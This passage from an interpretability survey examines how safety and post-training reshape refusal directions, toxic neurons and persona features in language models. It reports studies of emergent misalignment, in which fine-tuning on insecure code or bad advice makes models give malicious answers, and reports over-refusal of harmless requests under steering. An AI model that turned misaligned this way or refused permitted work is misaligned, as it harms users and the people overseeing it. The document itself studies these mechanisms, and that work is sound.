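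Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the method for models with different architectures. They compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3 8B and found an unanticipated latent for copyright refusals. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and weakening it suppressed such refusals, so the latent clearly affects behaviour. But neither model descends from the other, so its absence from the DeepSeek model doesn't show whether GPT-OSS had it before safety training. Jiralerspong and Bricken apply the word "exclusive" only to a model's representation, so the other model may still have learned the concept well.

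They developed a test that would be useful for comparing base and chat models. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a latent's direction, and steer both models. A judge model then rates how similar the effects are, and low similarity counts as high exclusivity. The copyright latent received the maximum exclusivity score. Between a base model and its chat version, a low exclusivity score would mean that the base model already responds to the direction in the same way. That would be evidence that fine-tuning changed when the feature fires rather than what it encodes.

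In preliminary experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with "mirror features", near-duplicates in the two reserved sets. They leave the cause open, but the worked example suggests a possible explanation. A reserved latent takes input only from its own model, so a chat latent can no longer subtract the base model's reading. If it reads only the concept's direction, it fires at 5 in both contexts. The base model then needs its own latent for context A, which creates a matching pair.

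Such pairs could be useful because each half has its own activation. A researcher could match the halves by direction and compare when they fire, which an ordinary crosscoder does not allow. Dumas and colleagues list a variant based on this idea, the tied crosscoder, in which one latent can have different activation strengths in the two models. In the worked example, a single latent could fire at 5 in both models in context A, and in context B at 5 in the chat model and 0 in the other, so the dictionary would not need a chat-only entry.

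### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning may change so little that even a reserved latent contributes almost nothing to reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the loss that rewards latents for predicting the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix}\right\|^2$$

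Here "ft" marks the fine-tuned model, the matrices $W$ hold the decoder directions, and $z_\Delta$ holds the activations of the non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The zero masks the shared latents, so they can't explain any of the difference. The training text also includes replies that each model wrote to sampled prompts, which concentrates the data where the models behave differently.

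The mask makes the method even more likely to conclude that fine-tuning changed what a feature encodes. In the worked example, the difference in context B is $5d$, and a non-shared latent has to account for that difference even if a shared latent for $d$ exists. Kassem and colleagues compensate by also steering the original model, before fine-tuning, with each latent they recover. If that model then shows the fine-tuned behaviour, they infer that the capability was already present but normally inactive.

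They applied the method to ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, and in each found a latent with a demonstrable effect. In models trained on bad advice, one latent controlled the harmful behaviour and a second was associated with refusal. Strengthening the second made both the fine-tuned model and its predecessor refuse even harmless questions. They inferred that fine-tuning had changed how an existing refusal mechanism was used. But the predecessors included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so this result, like Chopra's, concerns a model that had already been post-trained.

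Steering the earlier model is also an uneven test, because a failure to respond would be more informative than a response. Kassem and colleagues steered an earlier model to endorse a false claim from another model's fine-tuning data, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The earlier model had rejected the claim when asked directly. It must have been able to represent ovens and temperatures, but its response to the added direction doesn't show that it ever combined them in this way without steering. A failure to respond would rule out a change only in when the feature fires.

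To check whether the method reports differences that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every non-shared latent, the base direction made up between 0.492 and 0.506 of the two directions' combined length, so none looked specific to either copy. This rules out one kind of false positive, but features also fire identically in identical copies, so the test can't show how the method labels a change in when a feature fires. Testing that would require two models with the same directions, in which a known feature fires in different places.

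## Following representations through training checkpoints

Researchers can separate the effects of the training stages by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights from different points in training. Some developers release them, so researchers can measure the same direction or circuit at each stage and see when it changed. If a direction changes during supervised fine-tuning and then stays the same, later preference training can't have caused the change. Pretraining checkpoints provide a baseline by showing how much a direction changes while the model is only learning to predict text.

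### Moral directions across Olmo 3's training

Reblitz-Richardson tracked moral content across 25 states of Olmo 3 7B, including checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training. Each of three datasets of moral and neutral texts gave one moral direction, the difference between the mean activations on the two kinds of text. A moral text might describe a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and a neutral one a driver who slows down behind a cyclist. The three directions are distinct and span a three-dimensional moral subspace.

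This subspace formed early. Its cosine similarity with the fully pretrained version was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Its only large movement after that was the 40-degree turn during supervised fine-tuning, since the similarity stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 at every DPO and RL checkpoint.

Ordinary drift is unlikely to have caused the turn, because the subspace had stopped moving before post-training began. But Olmo 3's supervised data covers much more than safety, so the turn can't be attributed to refusal examples. The stability afterwards is also hard to interpret, because DPO and RL often use much smaller learning rates and may have moved the weights very little.

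Reblitz-Richardson describes the turn as a rigid rotation that kept the subspace's structure. This and the probe's unchanged accuracy are the study's best evidence that the content was preserved, provided that the components that use these directions rotated with them.

### A weak precursor of the refusal direction

Reblitz-Richardson found a refusal direction in both the base and chat versions of Olmo 3 7B by comparing activations on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. Both directions came from layer 16, at the position just before the reply. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, so 2.4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The corresponding share for the moral subspace before and after supervised fine-tuning is 57%.

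Two unrelated directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.012. A stricter baseline uses random directions that follow the model's pattern of variation, and 95% of their similarities fell below 0.070. The base model therefore has a direction that resembles the refusal direction more than chance would produce, but only weakly. Noise can't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

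The precursor also didn't develop into the refusal direction as pretraining went on. Over 13 checkpoints from the third stage of pretraining, its similarity to its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its similarity to the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. (These checkpoints all follow midtraining, which already included instruction data, so they can't show whether that data helped to create the precursor.)

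Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely built the refusal direction, which would be a change in what the feature encodes. Results from other model families support this. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the truthfulness directions of base and post-trained models were highly similar and that either model's direction could be used to steer the other. The refusal directions differed, and the base model's had limited effect when used to steer the post-trained model. Since the truthfulness direction did transfer, the weak transfer of the refusal direction isn't due to a general problem with moving directions between the two models.

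However, Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of 0.155 for refusal with 0.999 for moral content overstates the contrast in Olmo 3, because the two figures cover different periods of training. The 0.999 measures stability within pretraining, where the refusal precursor reached 1.0. The 0.155 compares a base model with a chat model, and by then the moral subspace had fallen to 0.757. The relevant gap, between 0.155 and 0.757, is still large.

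The two measurements also come from different positions. The moral directions are averaged over the words of a text, which are the same for both models. The refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt, where the chat template makes it hard to compare fairly with a base model and could lower the similarity.

A change only in when a feature fires could also produce the low value. Suppose a feature with direction $d$ fires on harmful words in the base model and, after fine-tuning, also fires at the end of the prompt. The difference of means at the end of the prompt would then contain $d$ in the chat model but not in the base model. The two directions would be nearly unrelated even though $d$ had not changed. One could test this by comparing the chat model's refusal direction with base-model directions from every position in the prompt.

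A harm feature that fires in a new place is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. If it were, the refusal direction in the chat model should resemble the harm direction at the end of the request, but Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, and Reblitz-Richardson found 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B. The feature that moved could still be an old one for declining a request.

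Another sign that the direction is new is that the chat model's activations vary very little along it. Its variance falls in the lowest tenth of comparable random directions, while the base model's precursor is at the 37th percentile. Post-training may have written refusal into a part of the residual stream that the model otherwise hardly used. Training puts little pressure on an SAE to learn such a direction, because missing it barely increases reconstruction error. This might be part of why Galichin and colleagues could rebuild only about a quarter of Gemma's refusal direction from base-model latents.

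### What the refusal decision depends on

A direction that the chat model uses to refuse must get its input from somewhere. Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiment on 42 pairs of requests tested which signals feed it. A pair might consist of a request for help to embezzle an employer's funds and one for help to manage them honestly. The experiment changed the activation $h$ for one request to

$$h' = h + P_k\,(h_{\text{twin}} - h)$$

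The matrix $P_k$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along $k$ moral directions. Widening the patch from 3 to 16 directions increased its effect on moral judgement but not on refusal. The harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the full patch's effect on refusal, and random directions reproduced almost none of it. Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a narrow harm signal, while moral judgement uses much more of the available moral content.

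The evidence that refusal doesn't depend on most moral content is stronger than the evidence that it depends on harm. In the first 23 pairs, the full patch moved the refusal reading by 0.083. The harm direction alone moved it by 0.026, and the moral subspace without the harm direction moved it by 0.013, which is below the study's detection limit of 0.024. If these effects add up, they account for a little less than half of the total. Harm is the largest input identified, but most of the difference in how the model treats the two requests remains unexplained. Some of it may come from the topic or particular words, since the requests in a pair can't be identical in everything except harm.

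All of this evidence comes from the finished chat model, so it doesn't show by itself what training changed. Together with the checkpoint results, it suggests that post-training connected an existing harm signal to a new refusal direction. That would be both a gating change for the harm feature and new content at the end of the prompt. To establish the gating change, a researcher would have to patch the same pairs in the base model and find that the harm signal has less effect there. Gupta and colleagues compared training stages by swapping attention patterns between DPO and RL checkpoints, but for a different behaviour.

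Other model families don't all follow Olmo 3:

| Model | Moral directions, effect on refusal | Moral directions, effect on judgement | Harm direction alone, effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In Llama, the moral directions also account for far more of the effect on refusal than the harm direction does. Qwen falls in between. With only 19 pairs, the interval for its gap between judgement and refusal runs from −0.04 to 0.25, so Reblitz-Richardson leaves Qwen undecided.

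The GPT-OSS-20B results compare directions but include no patching. During the chain of thought, the model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. At the end of the request, the cosine with the harm direction was 0.977, but a high value was almost guaranteed there because the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts. GPT-OSS can also change its decision while it reasons. When Reblitz-Richardson started its chain of thought with an argument that a benign request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested.

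Olmo 3 may be an unfortunate choice for the central experiment. On requests whose harm lies in the user's intent, such as laundering the proceeds of a sale, it refused only about 17% even at the highest severity. Llama refused nine out of ten comparable requests. Refusal in Olmo may depend on a narrow signal because its safety training was narrow, in which case the result is weak evidence about models that refuse more reliably. The study has a single author and a causal test in one main model, although Reblitz-Richardson published the analysis plan in advance.

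### Refusals by base models

If post-training built refusal from nothing, base models should not refuse. Yet they do. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, gave harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset to three models and found refusal rates of 48% for Llama 3 8B, 35% for Qwen2.5 7B and 16% for Mistral 7B. They cite a 2024 report by Kissane and colleagues of the same phenomenon. On another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, Llama and Qwen refused more than half. (The appendix lists the instruction-tuned version of Mistral for these experiments, so only Llama and Qwen are clear cases of base models.)

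Recent pretraining corpora presumably contain many published chatbot conversations, including refusals. A base model given a harmful question in a chat format may therefore continue with a refusal, as those conversations usually do. Whatever the cause, some mechanism for refusal must exist before safety training.

Yu and colleagues tried to isolate this machinery. They treated each row of an MLP's weight matrices as a unit that could be kept or switched off, and they looked for a small set of units that could refuse on its own. Every unit $i$ has a trainable number $q_i$, which sets a mask:

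$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma(q_i) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only $q$, to make refusals likely when the masked model receives harmful requests:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_t \log p_{m}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(q_i)$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal, and the last term encourages the mask to keep few units. (The original objective also scales this term by layer width and adds another term to keep refusal out of the units the mask excludes.) The resulting circuits contain less than 1% of each model's parameters. With attention intact and only these MLP units active, all three models refused 100% of the BeaverTails requests they were tested on.

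Yu and colleagues followed the circuit through safety training by fine-tuning the Llama base model on refusals and repeating the search at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. They measured overlap as the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap between successive circuits was 98% at the start of training and fell to 78% after 20 checkpoints. The overlap between the base model's circuit and those from several steps later was about 60%.

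Yu and colleagues interpret this as a refusal mechanism that exists before safety training and changes gradually during it. If so, safety training strengthens an existing mechanism, which fits poorly with a refusal direction that has almost no precursor.

### Whether the mask finds a circuit or creates one

The first term in the mask's objective is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, except that training changes which units are active instead of changing the weights. Choosing units can therefore create new behaviour, much as adjusting weights can. Llama 3 8B has about a million such units, and the circuit keeps 10,376 of them. Specifying such a selection takes up to about 84,000 bits, far more than specifying a stock apology. In principle, the search could assemble a refusal from parts that never worked together in the base model.

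The 100% refusal rate does little to rule this out. The objective includes no harmless requests, so a circuit that refuses every prompt would satisfy it perfectly. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the isolated circuits refuse harmless requests. With more than 99% of the MLP units switched off, the model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The circuit would then show only that the base model can produce the words of a refusal, not that it can limit them to harmful requests.

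Some evidence suggests that the circuit existed before the search. The search used only 100 harmful requests and 50 updates, which suggests that it didn't have to build much. Disabling the selected units also nearly eliminated the full models' refusals, while disabling random units had a smaller and less consistent effect. The selected units therefore take part in refusals the models produce without a mask, although the search had also optimised for this result.

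Independent searches at the same checkpoint had an average overlap of 26%, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 41% of their units. Chance would give an overlap of around half a per cent, so the searches do find some of the same units, but the overlap would be much higher if the model had a single refusal circuit. Yu and colleagues conclude that models implement refusal redundantly, and suggest that the shared units may support basic language ability. But a search flexible enough to build a refusal in many ways would produce the same pattern.

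This makes the decline from 98% to 78% hard to interpret. Each search started from the previous circuit, which favours a high overlap whether or not the mechanism stayed the same. The decline might come from changes in the model or from the search moving between equally good circuits. Repeating the search from an existing circuit on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much the overlap drops because of the search alone. A simpler test would be to run the base model's circuit unchanged in each later checkpoint and check whether it still produces refusals.

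Yu and colleagues also tested the circuits by restricting safety training to them. They compared this with training the same number of random units, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers on HarmBench:

| Model | Before training | Training random units | Training the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% |

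The trained values are averages over four runs. The circuits did better than random units in all three models, so the search had found units that are useful for refusal. But random units achieved about 60% to 80% of the improvement. Safety training evidently doesn't depend on a particular existing circuit, since it can install most of the behaviour almost anywhere in the MLPs.

Training the circuit also produced few refusals of harmless requests. After supervised training of the circuit, Llama refused 1.6% of harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 18.8% after training all layers with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights. But circuit training was less effective on harmful requests that look harmless, lowering the rate of harmful answers only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while full LoRA training lowered it to 50.5%. Circuit training may therefore produce few unnecessary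 refusals partly because the resulting model is less inclined to refuse any borderline request.

The objection to the mask weakens the claim that base models contain complete refusal circuits, but it resolves only part of the conflict with Olmo 3, because base models refuse some requests without a mask. A better explanation may be that the two studies measured different things. Reblitz-Richardson obtained the base model's direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests. In a base model, this comparison probably captures mostly subject matter, even if the model also refuses some of the harmful requests.

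An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the base model uses exactly the chat model's refusal direction, with strength 1, on the 30% of harmful requests that it refuses. On average this adds 0.3 along the refusal direction. If the difference in subject matter has length 2 and is unrelated to refusal, the cosine between the base model's direction and the refusal direction is

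$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.15$$

This is about what Reblitz-Richardson measured. A value of 0.155 is therefore compatible with a base model that already has the refusal direction and uses it on a minority of harmful requests. If so, fine-tuning changed when the feature fires.

One could test this directly by comparing the base model's activations on harmful requests it refuses with those on harmful requests it answers. Since both groups are harmful requests, taking the difference removes most of the subject matter. If the resulting direction resembles the chat model's refusal direction, then refusal uses an existing feature that fires more often after training. If it doesn't, the chat model represents refusal in a new way, even where the base model already produced the same words. With refusal rates between 35% and 48%, Llama and Qwen would provide plenty of examples of both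 refusals and answers.

### From supervised fine-tuning to preference training

Preference training could move the refusal direction established by supervised fine-tuning, or change how later layers respond to it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* on four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They computed a refusal vector from each supervised checkpoint, added it at various strengths to preference-trained models, and recorded how often those models refused.

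A simple model shows what such a curve can reveal. Let $a$ be the refusal feature's activation before steering, $\alpha$ the strength of the added vector, $c$ the cosine between that vector and the model's current refusal direction, $g$ the response of later layers, and $\theta$ a threshold. If $S$ is an S-shaped function, then

$$P(\text{refuse}) = S\big(g\,(a + \alpha c) - \theta\big)$$

A level shift changes $a$ and moves the curve sideways. A gating change alters $g$ and makes the curve steeper or flatter. If the direction has turned, $c$ falls and the curve also becomes flatter, but computing a new vector from the trained model brings $c$ back towards 1. Testing both the old and new vectors helps to distinguish a weaker response from a direction that has turned.

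Bhalla and colleagues found the expected S-shaped curves, and they single out one experimental variant of preference training, described below, that weakened the old vector's effect. This suggests that ordinary preference training leaves the refusal direction usable, much as DPO and RL left Olmo 3's moral subspace in place. The large change in the refusal direction that Du and Reblitz-Richardson observed between base and chat models may therefore come mainly from supervised fine-tuning. However, a steering test doesn't measure the angle between the old and new directions, and the old vector can still work after the direction has rotated moderately.

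The models' behaviour did change during preference training. All four became more willing to answer, because the preference data included pairs in which the preferred reply complied with an unsafe request:

| Model | Harmful responses, before / after DPO | Compliance with benign requests, before / after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 21.7% | 88.8% / 98.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 13.2% | 89.6% / 98.0% |
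| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 14.3% | 90.0% / 100% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 19.7% | 88.4% / 97.6% |

The models refused both harmful and benign requests less often, which is consistent with a level shift that lowers the refusal feature's activation on every prompt. Gating, meaning a higher threshold in later layers, would have the same effect on behaviour. Researchers could distinguish the two by measuring the feature's activation at the end of the same prompts before and after DPO. Lower activation on all of them would point to a level shift, while unchanged activation would point to gating.

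In one training variant, Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal by subtracting the refusal vector from the model's activations while it trained on preferred replies, so that the model would have to learn to make up for the subtraction. The best version for Llama produced fewer harmful responses than ordinary DPO (5.9% compared with 21.7%), but it also responded less to the original refusal vector. This drop was smaller with a vector computed from the trained model, which suggests that it came partly from a change in the refusal direction and partly from later layers becoming less sensitive to that direction.

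Bhalla and colleagues think that training pushed the model to work around the intervention, since reducing the subtracted vector's effect could lower the loss. When they instead added the vector during training on the rejected replies, the direction kept more of its effect. So a model can come to refuse more often while its original refusal direction loses influence. A study that tracks one fixed refusal vector through such training would wrongly record a decline in refusal.

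## Fine-tuning experiments in which the change is known

Comparisons of released models can rarely separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of post-training. Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model themselves, because they choose the data and the objective and can train another copy on different data as a control. An internal change that appears in only one copy probably comes from the difference in data. But these runs are usually much smaller and narrower than a developer's safety training.

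### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

In an early experiment of this kind, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, write less toxic text (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*). Safety here only means continuing a sentence without insults or obscenities. GPT-2 isn't a chat model, and it doesn't learn to refuse anything in this experiment.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments, labelled as toxic or not, to find where the model represents toxicity. The probe is a vector $w$ applied to the last layer's residual stream, averaged over a comment's tokens, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then compared $w$ with the output vector $d$ of every MLP neuron and kept the 128 neurons with the highest cosine similarity. Many of these output vectors point towards swear words, and others towards milder insults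 such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

The DPO training set contained 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while being steered towards $w$. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, including the vectors that the toxic neurons read ($r$) and write ($d$).

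What changed was how strongly the toxic neurons fired. On the same prompts, their average activation dropped because earlier layers now added an offset $\delta$ to the stream:

$$a' = \sigma(r \cdot (h + \delta)) = \sigma(r \cdot h + r \cdot \delta), \qquad r \cdot \delta < 0$$

The offset comes from tiny changes in the output vectors of many earlier neurons. Most of these vectors moved in the direction opposite to $\delta$. Lee and colleagues explain this by GPT-2's activation function, which gives inactive neurons slightly negative values instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training changes its output vector by $-0.01\delta$, the change contributes $-0.1 \times -0.01\delta = 0.001\delta$, so a thousand such neurons would produce the whole offset.

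After DPO, the toxic neurons fire less, while $r$ and $d$ stay where they were, so the change at their layer is a timing change. The output vectors of earlier neurons did move, but none moved far enough to change its meaning. Lee and colleagues say that DPO "bypasses" the toxic vectors, which could be misread as a gating change, where the toxic signal is still there and later layers ignore it.

The change could also be a level shift. The offset was similar across the prompts that Lee and colleagues recorded, but they chose all of those prompts to provoke toxicity. Suppose the input $r \cdot h$ to a toxic neuron is 3 on such a prompt and −2 on ordinary text, and training subtracts 3 from both. The neuron's activation falls from about 3 to 0 on the toxic prompt and stays near 0 on ordinary text, so the change looks selective even though the offset is uniform. Distinguishing a selective change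 from a uniform one would require recording the neuron's input, before the activation function, on neutral prompts too.

The set-up also made a drop in these particular neurons likely, because Lee and colleagues generated the rejected continuations by steering towards $w$ and used the same $w$ to select the neurons. It is also unsurprising that the weights stayed close to the originals, since DPO penalises departures from the frozen copy. Lee and colleagues suspect this penalty is why the changes are so small and widely spread. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so their result may not apply to it.

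### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic neurons fire less after DPO, but not that this is why the text becomes less toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in GPT-2 medium and three larger models with activation patching. They took the model from before DPO, set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, and measured how much of DPO's improvement this reproduced. For Llama 3.1 8B the calculation is

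$$\frac{0.496 - 0.488}{0.496 - 0.241} \approx 3\%$$

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO | Share from toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

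The neurons in the original explanation account for at most a quarter of the fall in toxicity, and for almost none of it in two of the models. The rest comes from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less along the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. These opposing changes largely cancel, and the net difference reduces toxicity.

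Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector $d$ points towards or away from $w$ and whether its activation $a$ starts positive or negative. A neuron contributes $a\,(d \cdot w)$ to toxicity, so its contribution falls when $a$ falls if $d$ points towards $w$, and when $a$ rises if $d$ points away. Every neuron whose activation change lowered its contribution has to belong to one of these groups, so they are not four separate mechanisms. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons that point towards $w$ and start with a positive activation, which make up only about a quarter of the neurons that helped in Llama.

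Patching all four groups is more informative about the three hypotheses, because it leaves the original model's output vectors in place and changes only how strongly the neurons fire. This alone reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and in GPT-2 and Mistral it lowered toxicity more than DPO did. A larger reduction is expected, since the patch leaves out every neuron that DPO had shifted toward more toxicity. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require new output directions in the MLPs. The patched values are averages over all prompts and tokens, so they can't contain a change that is specific to certain contexts. If averages are enough, a level shift may explain the result just as well as a change in which inputs make the neurons fire.

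However, avoiding swear words is much easier than refusing harmful requests. To avoid swearing, the model has to make some tokens less likely wherever they might come up, which a uniform shift can do, but whether it refuses has to depend on the request.

### A synthetic language with unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built a task in which safety depends on the request. They reasoned that a request is unsafe because of the combination of its verb and object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are fine. In their artificial language, a grammar generates strings of text tokens, and task tokens specify which operations the model should perform on them. Each operation replaces every text token with another according to a fixed one-to-one table. Whether an input counts as unsafe depends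 on which tasks it combines with which part of the grammar.

They trained a small transformer to follow such instructions. Then they fine-tuned it to output a "null" token for unsafe inputs, as a stand-in for a refusal, and to keep following the instructions in safe ones. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method that also lowers the probability of the unsafe answer. With all three methods, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The methods that produced safer models separated the clusters further.

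Jain and colleagues traced the clusters to the change in the first weight matrix of the MLPs, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. If one simplifies the change to a single pair of directions, $\Delta W = s\,u v^\top$, its effect on a stream $h$ is

$$W_{\text{after}}\,h = W_{\text{before}}\,h + s\,(v \cdot h)\,u$$

Here $v$ determines which inputs the change affects, and $u$ determines what it adds. Unsafe inputs had a large component along the directions corresponding to $v$, while safe inputs had almost none. The directions corresponding to $u$ lay mostly outside the range of outputs the old matrix could produce.

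The shape of the matrix could partly explain that last result. The first matrix of an MLP typically has four times as many outputs as inputs, so the old weights can reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and even a random $u$ would lie mostly outside them. But Jain and colleagues ran the same measurement on a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and much less of the change lay outside the old range. The effect therefore comes from the safety objective and not from fine-tuning in general. They also scaled $\Delta W$ up gradually from zero and found that behaviour changed mainly on unsafe inputs, which is evidence that the weight change plays a causal role.

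This change is a mixture of the hypotheses. The added component along $u$ is new content, because the old weights couldn't have written it. The input $v \cdot h$ has to come from a signal from lower layers that already separates unsafe from safe requests, so an earlier signal gets a new effect, as in a gating change. Earlier layers were trained too, so part of that signal may be new. Reblitz-Richardson's results on Olmo 3 suggested a similar arrangement, with an existing harm signal connected to a refusal direction that had almost no precursor.

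But the synthetic task probably makes fine-tuning more likely to add new content, because nothing in the grammar or the substitution tables trains the model to distinguish "unsafe" combinations beforehand. A base model trained on human text has already been trained on text about poisons, crimes and people who refuse to help with them. Jain and colleagues repeated some measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with 500 safe and unsafe instructions, and found similar clusters in the chat versions. They compared base models with chat models, though, so the differences again include the effects of all of post-training.

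### Personas that harmful data strengthens

Other experiments start from an aligned model and make it less aligned. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on intentionally insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with other harmful datasets and with reinforcement learning. It also appeared in models that had received no safety training, so a loss of safety training can't be the whole cause.

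Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism with an SAE of about two million latents, fitted to a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They compared the latents' activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Several latents whose activations had risen seemed to represent a kind of character. In the 2025 preprint of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they named the most influential one the "toxic persona" latent. It fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and in chat prompts it fires on attempts to give the assistant a different character.

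Like other fixed dictionaries, the one used in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) favours the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes when a feature fires. The procedure narrows the search further because its first step selects the latents whose activations differ most between the two models. A feature that fires as before but has gained a new effect would not reach the second step.

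But Wang and colleagues also steered the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, and the toxic persona latent moved it towards misalignment more than any other latent did. The later layers therefore already responded harmfully to this direction, and fine-tuning only had to make the latent fire. Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment did not test the earlier model this way. Successful steering still doesn't prove that the model used the direction this way on its own, as Kassem and colleagues' oven temperature example showed, but this is more plausible here because the latent fires on villains' speech in ordinary text.

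Later work on open models broadly agrees. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas became more active, and features for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. They searched a million web documents for the source of the influential features and retrieved stories of villains and domination. This fits the idea that the features formed in pretraining, but finding documents that match a feature doesn't show that the feature would be missing without them.

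A smaller replication, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), gives some reason for caution. It fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice and compared the average shift in their activations at the last template token with 131,072 SAE directions. It identified ten relevant features in each model, including an "evil persona" and a "fictional villain". Removing the ten made misaligned answers much rarer but didn't eliminate them. In Llama, the features' cosine similarities with the shift ranged from 0.079 to 0.134. If the ten directions are roughly at right angles to one another, they together account for about 11% of the shift's squared length. The same features also rose in a copy trained on good medical advice, so some of the increase has nothing to do with the harm in the data. The size of this rise surprised the experimenters,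 though it was smaller than the rise with bad advice.

### Assistant features that fall

Harmful fine-tuning also weakens some latents. For OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Dupre la Tour took the thousand latents in the GPT-4o dictionary whose activation had fallen most after training on bad advice, and strengthened each in turn in the misaligned models. Several restored good behaviour. Of the ten with the strongest effect, most relate to answering questions, explaining or giving advice, but one, less expectedly, fires on grief-filled news and deep remorse.

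Strengthening the latent whose activation fell the most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other latent that restored alignment made the answers less coherent. The assistant persona feature fires on instructional prose in web text. In conversations, it fires most strongly at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where no other latent is as active.

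A latent fitted to the base model, with a clear meaning in web documents, is the most active one at the position where every reply begins. Post-training could have made this feature for helpful explanation fire there, which would be a small example of what the timing hypothesis predicts for ordinary chat training. Confirming this would require running the base model on the marker at that position, since the latent might already respond to it.

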